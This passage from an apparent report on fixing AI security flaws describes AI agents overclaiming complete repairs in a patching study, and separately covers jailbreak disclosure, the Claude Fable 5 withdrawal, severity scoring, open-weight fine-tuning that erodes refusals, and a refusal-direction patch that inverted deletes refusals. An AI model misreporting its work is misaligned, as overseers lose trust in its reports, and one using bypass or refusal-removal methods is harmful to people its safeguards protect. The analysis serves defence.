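The method also depends on the developer hearing about an attack soon and acting fast. Even then, Peng and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own when a single answer can do great harm.

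### When repeated repair is enough

Majumdar and Chavan showed that repeated testing and repair can eventually stop every attack on a fixed list if updates never undo earlier repairs. The time this takes depends heavily on how much of the list each repair covers.

Suppose there are N attacks and each round of testing picks one at random. When k of them still work, the chance of hitting one is k/N, so the average wait for the next repair is N/k rounds. Adding up the waits gives

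N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For 1,000 attacks, that comes to about 7,485 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the same formula with N = 10 gives about 29 rounds. This is why it is better to train on a thousand imitations of an attack than to block its exact words. If a repair only sometimes fixes the whole family, the process takes longer but still eventually fixes every family, as long as failed repairs don't damage earlier ones.

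The guarantee weakens if the system keeps growing and new attacks keep becoming possible, as when a shop keeps connecting new tools to its assistant. The developer may then eventually block each attack without ever reaching a point when none works.

Majumdar and Chavan then ask what would make an attacker give up. They treat the search for a flaw as a race. An attacker who puts in effort a finds a way in at rate ra, while the developer finds and fixes the flaw at rate m, so the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). After that, the attack works for an average time of 1/μ, where μ is the rate of repair. If access is worth v per week and each unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected profit is

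(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

Each extra unit of effort brings in less than the one before. If even the smallest effort costs more than it earns, the attacker stays away, and that happens when

m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Suppose access is worth $2,000 a week, and a $1,000 unit of effort would find a way in after ten weeks on average, so r is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.2. If the developer needs ten weeks on average to find the flaw on its own, it has to repair a breach within half a week to make the attack pointless. If it needs five weeks on average, it has a week to repair the breach.

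Faster repair also helps when an attack is still worthwhile for the attacker. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the attacker gets in 58% of the time whether the developer pays only for more testing or also for faster repair, but faster repair cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units. The numbers are invented to illustrate the theory. The benefit also assumes that harm builds up over time, so faster repair would do little for a shop whose whole customer list had leaked in one email.

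A developer also needs to know whether a repair has worked. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that it keep two growing collections, one of attacks it has already dealt with and one of harmless requests. Every update has to block all the attacks and allow all the harmless requests, so an update can't pass by blocking everything. If a system's answers to the same request vary, one successful retest is not enough, and the developer has to state what failure rate it will accept. Passing doesn't show that the update will block attacks outside the collection.

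### Do repairs hold?

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) studied patches to ordinary software, not fixes to models. It had AI agents attack and repair five pieces of software whose flaws had no published fixes. In one experiment, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent, which could read the change, tried to get in again. The defender submitted new code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

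The 98% figure doesn't measure how often attackers get past patches, because the attacker also won if the defender's change stopped the program from building or working properly. The rounds were also not separate trials. The same agents carried on from one to the next, so a defender with a bad approach could lose repeatedly. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in.

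After a change had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack still worked in 92 of 524 test periods, or about 18%. In some of those periods the defender had not finished its patch, so the rate for finished patches could be different. The agents also often overestimated their own repairs. In nine of the 12 cases on these programs where an agent claimed a complete repair and the score was known, the repair did not get a full score.

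Ordinary software should be easier to fix than a model, since it has lines of code to find and correct. The results therefore suggest that testing a model's new filter with only the prompt that led to the repair is not enough. Attackers of a hosted model do have a harder task than the attacking agents, because they cannot read the new filter and have to work out what has changed from its refusals.

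### How CSET's forecast has fared

In March 2022, Lohn and Hoffman told security teams to expect slower and imperfect patches for models, and a shift in responsibility for security from vendors to users. Evidence at the time supported this forecast. The winner of a contest to protect image-recognition systems had trained on over a billion images, but its accuracy had dropped from 79% to 62% and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. OpenAI had found a bug connected with GPT-3's training data but did not fix it, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

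The prediction that patches would be imperfect was correct. Every generation of classifier has needed a successor, and the first fix for Copilot's data leak closed one route but left another open. The forecast of slow and costly fixes looks too pessimistic for hosted models, because developers found they could change the filters around a model without changing its weights. A filter that adds 1% to computing costs is far better than a model that loses 17 points of accuracy, though the filter is a worse solution for biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks.

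Responsibility has shifted only partly from developers to deployers. Developers of hosted models still write and install most fixes for jailbreaks, and their customers can't do this themselves. The forecast of a shift fits prompt injection better, because no developer can promise to stop it, so the damage depends largely on what the deployer lets its system do.

Sharing a working attack on an AI system still helps defenders to test a repair, but it now carries much the same danger as publishing an attack on ordinary software. Lohn and Hoffman recommended sharing more demonstration attacks, so that users could test their own systems, because they considered these attacks too unreliable to be much use in the real world. That judgment is now the most outdated part of their analysis, since EchoLeak needed one email and a universal jailbreak can work for anyone who copies it.

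## Who decides how serious a newly found flaw is?

Developers can't start fixing a flaw until they hear about it and decide it is worth fixing. Outsiders find many of the flaws in AI systems, and they often disagree with developers about how much those flaws matter. In June 2026, one such disagreement between Anthropic and the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

### How a report normally reaches someone who can fix the flaw

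Suppose a security researcher buys a lamp from the furniture shop and notices that changing one digit in the link to her order brings up a stranger's name and address. If she posts this online, thieves can use it the same day, but a thief may find it even if she keeps quiet. Most researchers use coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, usually no more than a few months, and then publish. The deadline gives the company more reason to fix the flaw quickly.

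Many companies invite reports of flaws. A disclosure policy tells researchers where to send them and what they may test. Some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports.

If the flaw is in software that many shops use, a message to one of them isn't enough. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases since 1988. It takes in reports, works with the affected companies on fixes and then publishes an advisory. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, as EchoLeak did, so that a supplier and a customer know they are discussing the same one. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many companies use to decide what to fix first.

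### Where the route breaks down for AI

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no such channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Companies that release models did better: 48% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws, and 8% had no channel.

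A company may fix a flaw in its AI even if its policy doesn't mention AI. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, had such a policy and still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. But a researcher could not have known from the policy that they would.

Where policies do mention AI, acceptance depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies included or excluded each one:

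| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble those their security teams already know, and of flaws such as model extraction that threaten their own property. Of the five kinds in the table, they are least willing to accept jailbreaks. Google's policy excluded them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. OpenAI excluded them on the grounds that problems in a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

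Google's first reason makes sense for the pirate's insults, which only the customer who asked for them will read. It fails for chemical weapon instructions, which endanger people outside the conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that such problems need long-term work, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A more practical reason for limits is that if a company paid for every report of a rude poem, its staff would have little time left for serious reports.

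As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies run bounty programmes that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by rules they can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

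Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak of this kind is dangerous. But once the developer has fixed it, continuing to ban disclosure mainly protects the company's reputation. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay them.

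A researcher outside these programmes may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, and both writers work in a field that would benefit from easier terms. But Barton-Cooper used the address that SpaceXAI's bounty programme gives for reports about its models.

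### One flaw, a dozen forms

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and whoever finds it has to report it to each company separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients rarely pass reports on to other developers.

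The forms can also leave out information the developer needs. Someone who reports a flaw in "Claude" might have used any of several versions, through Anthropic's website or inside another company's product, and most forms collect only the model's name. At the furniture shop, the customer who finds the flaw may not even know that name. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers whose model it is.

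In March 2025, Longpre and others called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover AI, and a shared system for passing reports on. Longpre and colleagues then built a version of that system, the FLARE-AI website, with advice from 49 experts. A reporter answers at least six questions, and the site turns the answers into one standard report for every organisation the flaw affects. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. When the site opened on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

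FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's reporting platform, among other routes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers and other affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

A CVE number suits some AI flaws better than others. If the flaw is in a programming tool that people install, they can use the number to find out which version to replace. If it is a jailbreak of a hosted model, customers have nothing to install, and a detailed notice could help attackers if even one affected developer had not finished its fix. Developers would still benefit from CERT/CC's private warning to all of them at once.

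### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government learned of the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline when a company's chief executive spoke to senior officials. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

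Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told government officials about the work, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, identifies Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the official Jassy alerted.

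Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Its warning is therefore harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival, although Amazon also develops models. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements about the order mentions Amazon reporting the bypass to Anthropic first.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Constantin summarises this as the government ordering Anthropic to "kill both models", which goes further than the order Anthropic described, though the practical effect was the same.

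In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order, but it was still partly guessing at what it had to fix.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of models. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

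Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Was the flaw serious enough?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that Anthropic was responsible for patching any flaw, big or small. The government had reason to be concerned. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic had written that it knew of no safeguards strong enough for such a release. Ten days later, officials knew that researchers at a large company had got past the new ones. Officials could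 not easily tell how much further the same method might go.

Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor. It said the Amazon researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend computer systems. It later tested weaker models on the same material, and several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

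Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Every safeguard in the industry can fail against a narrow jailbreak, so in its view, requiring a recall whenever one is found would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It had designed Fable 5 expecting some attacks to succeed. Jailbreaks were meant to be narrow or expensive, and monitoring was meant to catch those that worked. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, a policy that it acknowledged harmed its relations with customers.

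The test of weaker models is Anthropic's best evidence. If a model that anyone can already use gives the same answers, an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But the test covers only the answers in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that the same method would have drawn more dangerous answers from Fable 5 on harder code, where the weaker models would have failed. Anthropic maintains that the method unlocked only one borderline kind of task.

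Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. Its 12 June statement mentioned a few minor, known flaws, but not the code for exploiting one of them. On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged the code but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work. Yet the detailed rules it published after the model's return put developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block. Simple demonstration code may do little harm, but under those rules the safeguards should have blocked it.

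Sacks and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. A developer can owe its customers a repair for a small flaw without having to withdraw the product until the repair is ready. Software companies fix small flaws this way every week. Anthropic fixed the flaw while calling it minor, which is consistent with Sacks's rule. But the rule doesn't explain why the model had to be unavailable in the meantime. That requirement made sense only if the government believed the flaw was serious.

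### What the new classifier achieved

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In the rest, Anthropic expects the answer to be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

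The 99% figure covers only one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other ways of getting the same answers, or how it performs against an attacker who studies its refusals and rewords the request. It also doesn't show that the world became much safer. Blocking the technique protects against very little if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new, but is more valuable if the government's worry was justified and the technique could have gone further.

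Programmers are worse off because the classifier wrongly flags more of their ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. If one more request in every 1,000 were flagged, a company whose programmers send 20,000 requests a week would have 20 more sent to the weaker model each week.

The tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, are a broader measure of its safeguards.

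### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way of describing how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
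| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers speed up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

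The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so an answer scores higher if it helps experts as well as beginners, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak could take great patience to operate and still produce an attack that no human expert could have written.

The scorer adds up the four results to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

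The scorer can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. The scorer might raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very damaging answer, such as one that reveals a new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. The scorer might also raise it if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the level.

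Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into a vast number of computers. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing, because any security scanner can also find the flaw.

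A score can rise or fall over time, so it needs a date. It falls when better public tools reduce the capability gain, and rises when a forum post increases the flaw's discoverability. The scorer also has to find out what other models can do, which took Anthropic some time in June even with only one report to examine.

Because this scale measures jailbreaks against other available tools, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. The lower rating is correct for an individual jailbreak, because blocking an answer that people can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. But each developer can then justify its own weaknesses by pointing to the others, and the standard for all of them may sink towards that of the least secure model.

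### Does the scale avoid the problems of CVSS?

Security teams have scored ordinary software flaws for more than 20 years, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* applies that experience to Anthropic's proposal. A common complaint about CVSS is that people treat its score as a measure of risk. The basic score describes how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to use it, and attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. For example, Log4Shell still has a basic score of 10 out of 10, even for a company that removed the component years ago.

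Anthropic's scale does better here, because two of its axes concern how soon an attack is likely. It still relies on judgement, whereas people using CVSS can now also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. A good equivalent for jailbreaks would need the misuse records that each developer keeps to itself.

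Another weakness of both systems is that they add up scores for unlike things. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes, while another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7. The first gives expert attackers serious help but is hard to find and use, while the second gives almost anyone a little help. A bank would probably want the first fixed sooner. Addition would be reasonable if each point multiplied the danger by the same amount on every axis, but Anthropic has offered no evidence that it does. The power to raise a level can correct some of these cases, but it makes scores less consistent.

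Scorers also disagree when they use CVSS, even though it is a mature standard with detailed instructions. For example, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak differed from the one in the US government's vulnerability database. Scores for jailbreaks will probably vary more, because the scorer has to judge what would help an expert attacker.

*Beyond CVSS*, published by the bounty programme company Intigriti, raises three difficulties with using such scores for AI. They can overlook where the system is used, they can overlook its business and legal setting, and it can be unclear whether they reflect the harm done or the cleverness of the bypass. Anthropic's scale handles the third well, because a crude trick that works at once scores higher on ease than an ingenious one that takes weeks. It does little about the first two. A shop whose assistant can pay refunds needs to know what a flaw could do to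 its own system, but the scale rates the danger of helping a hacker. It would rank a prompt injection that emails out the customer list very low or not at all.

Anthropic's scale also leaves out the number of models that a technique affects, because its breadth measure counts only targets and tasks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scheme from Mozilla's AI bounty programme, instead starts with how many models and companies a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on ten companies' models is harder to contain, because attackers can keep using it until all ten have fixed it.

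In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale, modelled on CVSS. The scale grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes. A scale with only those three would give a jailbreak the same score before and after someone posted it online. Scores would be more stable, but a developer would need another way to recognise that a secret flaw had become urgent.

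### Who does the scoring?

Even a good scale can give a convenient answer if the company with the most to lose applies it. The most important judgment in Anthropic's draft is whether the capability gain is zero, because scoring ends there if it is. In June, Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding gave no capability gain. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak that led to the order would probably have been scored CJS-0. Anthropic may well have been right, but a rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent a company from setting the initial score too low.

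Developers have the best evidence of how serious a flaw is, because they can run an attack's prompts on versions of the model that outsiders can't use and search their logs to see whether anyone has already tried them. But they also like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to act.

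The proposal is for developers to publish their grading rules now and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an outside organisation would receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish figures on how long repairs took. It would hold working jailbreaks, so it would need strong security of its own. It would also depend on developers for test access, and could be slower than a company's own staff in an emergency.

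Part of this already exists for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. After the model's return, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, with better terms than its programme for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and Anthropic still decides how severe each jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to government pressure, reasoning that jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons are at least as dangerous as cyber ones.

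With an independent score in June, officials could have relied on more than Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply. They would still have had to decide what to do at each level, which is a political decision. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out the process and the evidence required.

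## What happens when a model can no longer be changed or recalled?

The repairs described so far mostly apply to hosted models, whose developers can add a classifier or take the model offline. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options for good. It can release a better version later, but the old file keeps working on every computer that has a copy.

### What the developer loses and the deployer takes on

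Suppose the furniture shop stops renting its assistant and downloads an open-weight model to run on its own computer. If a thief tricks the new assistant into paying refunds, the model's developer doesn't see it happen and has no account to ban. A fix from the developer helps the shop only if someone there hears about it and installs it.

The shop also benefits, because its customers' messages can stay on its own machines and no outside company can alter or withdraw the model it tested. But the shop now has to do the work that the developer and the cloud host used to do. It has to run the filters, read the logs, follow news of flaws in the model and the software that runs it, and decide when to switch the model off. A bank can hire people for this, but a furniture shop will probably leave it to whoever maintains its website.

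### A flaw found a year after release

Suppose a developer publishes a model, and a year later a researcher finds that a string of odd characters makes the model ignore its system prompt. The developer trains a corrected version within two weeks.

The original weights are the easiest part to deal with, because the developer can post a new version with a warning and delete the old file from its own page. Copies on other sites and private disks remain unchanged. The developer also has no list of people to warn, because anyone can download the weights without signing a contract.

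Altered copies are harder to fix. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports about 2,700 models on Hugging Face labelled as derivatives of four small originals. Some derivatives of the flawed model will have inherited the flaw, while further training may have removed it from others or changed the characters that trigger it. Correcting the original doesn't repair any of them, so their owners have to repeat their alterations on the new version or find a way to patch the copy they have.

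The flaw also reaches products whose users have never heard of the model. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American companies. They warned that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. One of their cases was Composer 2, a model in the programming tool Cursor. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the original, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a flaw in Moonshot's model would have had no reason to think it affected Cursor.

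Even a company that knows which models it uses may need time to replace one. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it could need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most other uses almost immediately.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. The Cursor customer could have searched such a list for Moonshot's name. The list would help honest companies make repairs faster, but it would not stop criminals from using the old copy, which they may keep because its safeguards are weak.

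### How harmless training can weaken safeguards

Many deployers fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. The shop might use 5,000 old conversations between its staff and customers. The training adjusts the weights so that the model answers more like the staff. If none of the conversations contains a refusal, nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping its ability to refuse, and the adjustments may damage that ability by accident.

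Han and Takahashi review several explanations from earlier research. One is that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that begins "I can't help with that" rarely goes on to give dangerous instructions. But training it on thousands of examples that begin "Of course" can make that opening more likely, even for questions the model used to refuse.

Other people remove the safeguards on purpose. The House investigation estimates the cost at $4,400 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in August 2026. The removal lowered the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. FAR.AI estimated that finding one universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 cost at least about three times as much. Anthropic could have blocked that jailbreak the following week, but Zhipu can't restore the refusals in a copy that someone else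 has altered.

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in a model's weights survive fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks defeat such defences.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

In November 2026, Han and Takahashi, two researchers at a Japanese government institute, measured how much public fine-tuned models had lost and tried to repair them without retraining. Most of the work used two families of small models, one based on Meta's Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen. They gave each model prompts from 15 public tests, and three AI judges voted on answers that had no simple right or wrong.

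The patch relies on a discovery about how models refuse. One can picture each of the long lists of numbers that a model calculates as it works, the same kind that Anthropic's probe reads, as a point in space. Harmful requests tend to produce points that lie to one side of those for harmless requests. The patch uses that difference in three steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, average the points for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is the safety direction *v*. In the version the researchers favour, each layer of the model has its own.
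2. Calculate a small change to some of the weights in each layer. If *W* is one block of weights, the patched block is *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*), where λ sets the strength.
3. Add the change to any fine-tuned model from the same family. The deployer can remove it again later.

The formula enlarges the part of a layer's output that points along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part is 3 and λ is 0.2, it becomes 3.6. Finding the direction took a minute or two on one older AI chip, and the same patch then worked for every model in the family.

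The average scores, with higher numbers better on every row, were:

| Measure | Llama: original | Fine-tuned | Patched | Qwen: original | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resists cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answers harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
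| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

Fine-tuning clearly damaged the models, often in unexpected ways. In both families, it weakened knowledge and reasoning more than resistance to harmful requests. The Qwen models resisted harmful requests about as well as before but became much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

The Llama averages also overstate the loss of safety. One of the eight "fine-tuned" models was the raw version, which predates Meta's instruction training, so its score doesn't measure a loss caused by fine-tuning. Without it, resistance to harmful requests falls by an average of 3.1 points instead of 4.9, and resistance to cyber misuse by 0.6 instead of 4.8. Among the other seven, one lost 14 points on harmful requests and another gained six. A model trained to call software functions lost 5.7 points, three times as much as one whose maker had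 tried to remove its refusals. A deployer therefore can't judge a model's safety from its stated purpose.

The patch raised the Llama models' resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points, to above the original level. A rival method, RESTA, raised it by only 5.9 points but made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, and the two methods had the same overall average. Three of the Llama models became worse overall after the patch. On Qwen models with 27 billion weights, a size closer to what a business might use, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered willingness to answer harmless ones by 7.6.

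These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of items, and using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. In some cases the verdict changed from compliance to refusal even though the two answers began almost identically. The researchers also drew the prompts for finding the direction and for testing the patch from the same 15 tests, which makes success easier than with unfamiliar requests.

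No one attacked the patched models adaptively, and fixed tests have been poor predictors of what a determined attacker can do. The formula also works in reverse, deleting the part of the output that leads to refusal when λ is set to −1. Han and Takahashi cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of deletion made some Qwen models comply with up to about 80% of harmful test requests. They therefore want to control who gets the patches.

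A second paper, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), proposes a similar repair, which copies the refusal direction from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Both methods require the deployer to know which original model its own was fine-tuned from. Cursor's customers didn't know this, and they also had no access to the weights.

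### How many companies run open-weight models

Nobody has a reliable count of open-weight models in use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls adoption inherently hard to measure, since people can run downloaded models on their own equipment. The House investigation puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, because an engineer may download ten models just to try them and a company may serve millions of people with a single download.

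Airbnb, the short-term rental company, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Another customised model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent $5,000 or more to run. The chairmen chose these companies as illustrations, so we can't infer much from them about the average American business. Airbnb runs its models on American computers, which keeps its customers' messages away from the Chinese developer but doesn't remove any flaws in the weights.

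### How securely they run them

Scans of the internet give more direct evidence of poor security. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and doesn't ask for a password. If an employee opens it to the internet so that colleagues can use it from home, strangers can also use it, copy its models or add their own.

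On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (55%), according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 3,091 servers, the list of models contained odd marker names, some of which included the server's own internet address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address instead of a recognised site. A marker may mean only that an automated program visited and left a label. A model from an unknown address is more worrying, because the server's owner might later use it by mistake.

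Other counts cover more kinds of software. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which had a basic web login in front. Mysterium sells privacy software and benefits from alarming numbers, and some of these services may check passwords another way. In *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, Underhill (2026) reports that increase over nine months, as measured by the internet-scanning company Censys. None of these scans can detect properly secured servers, so they don't show what share of deployers leave theirs exposed.

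A server can be vulnerable even if its owner never opens it to the internet. In August, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) described a flaw in the way Nvidia's NemoClaw software connected to Ollama on Windows computers. A hostile web page could trick the visitor's browser into treating the local model server as part of the page's site. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. Every deployer with the faulty setup had to change it, although the weights needed no repair.

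### Old versions of hosted models

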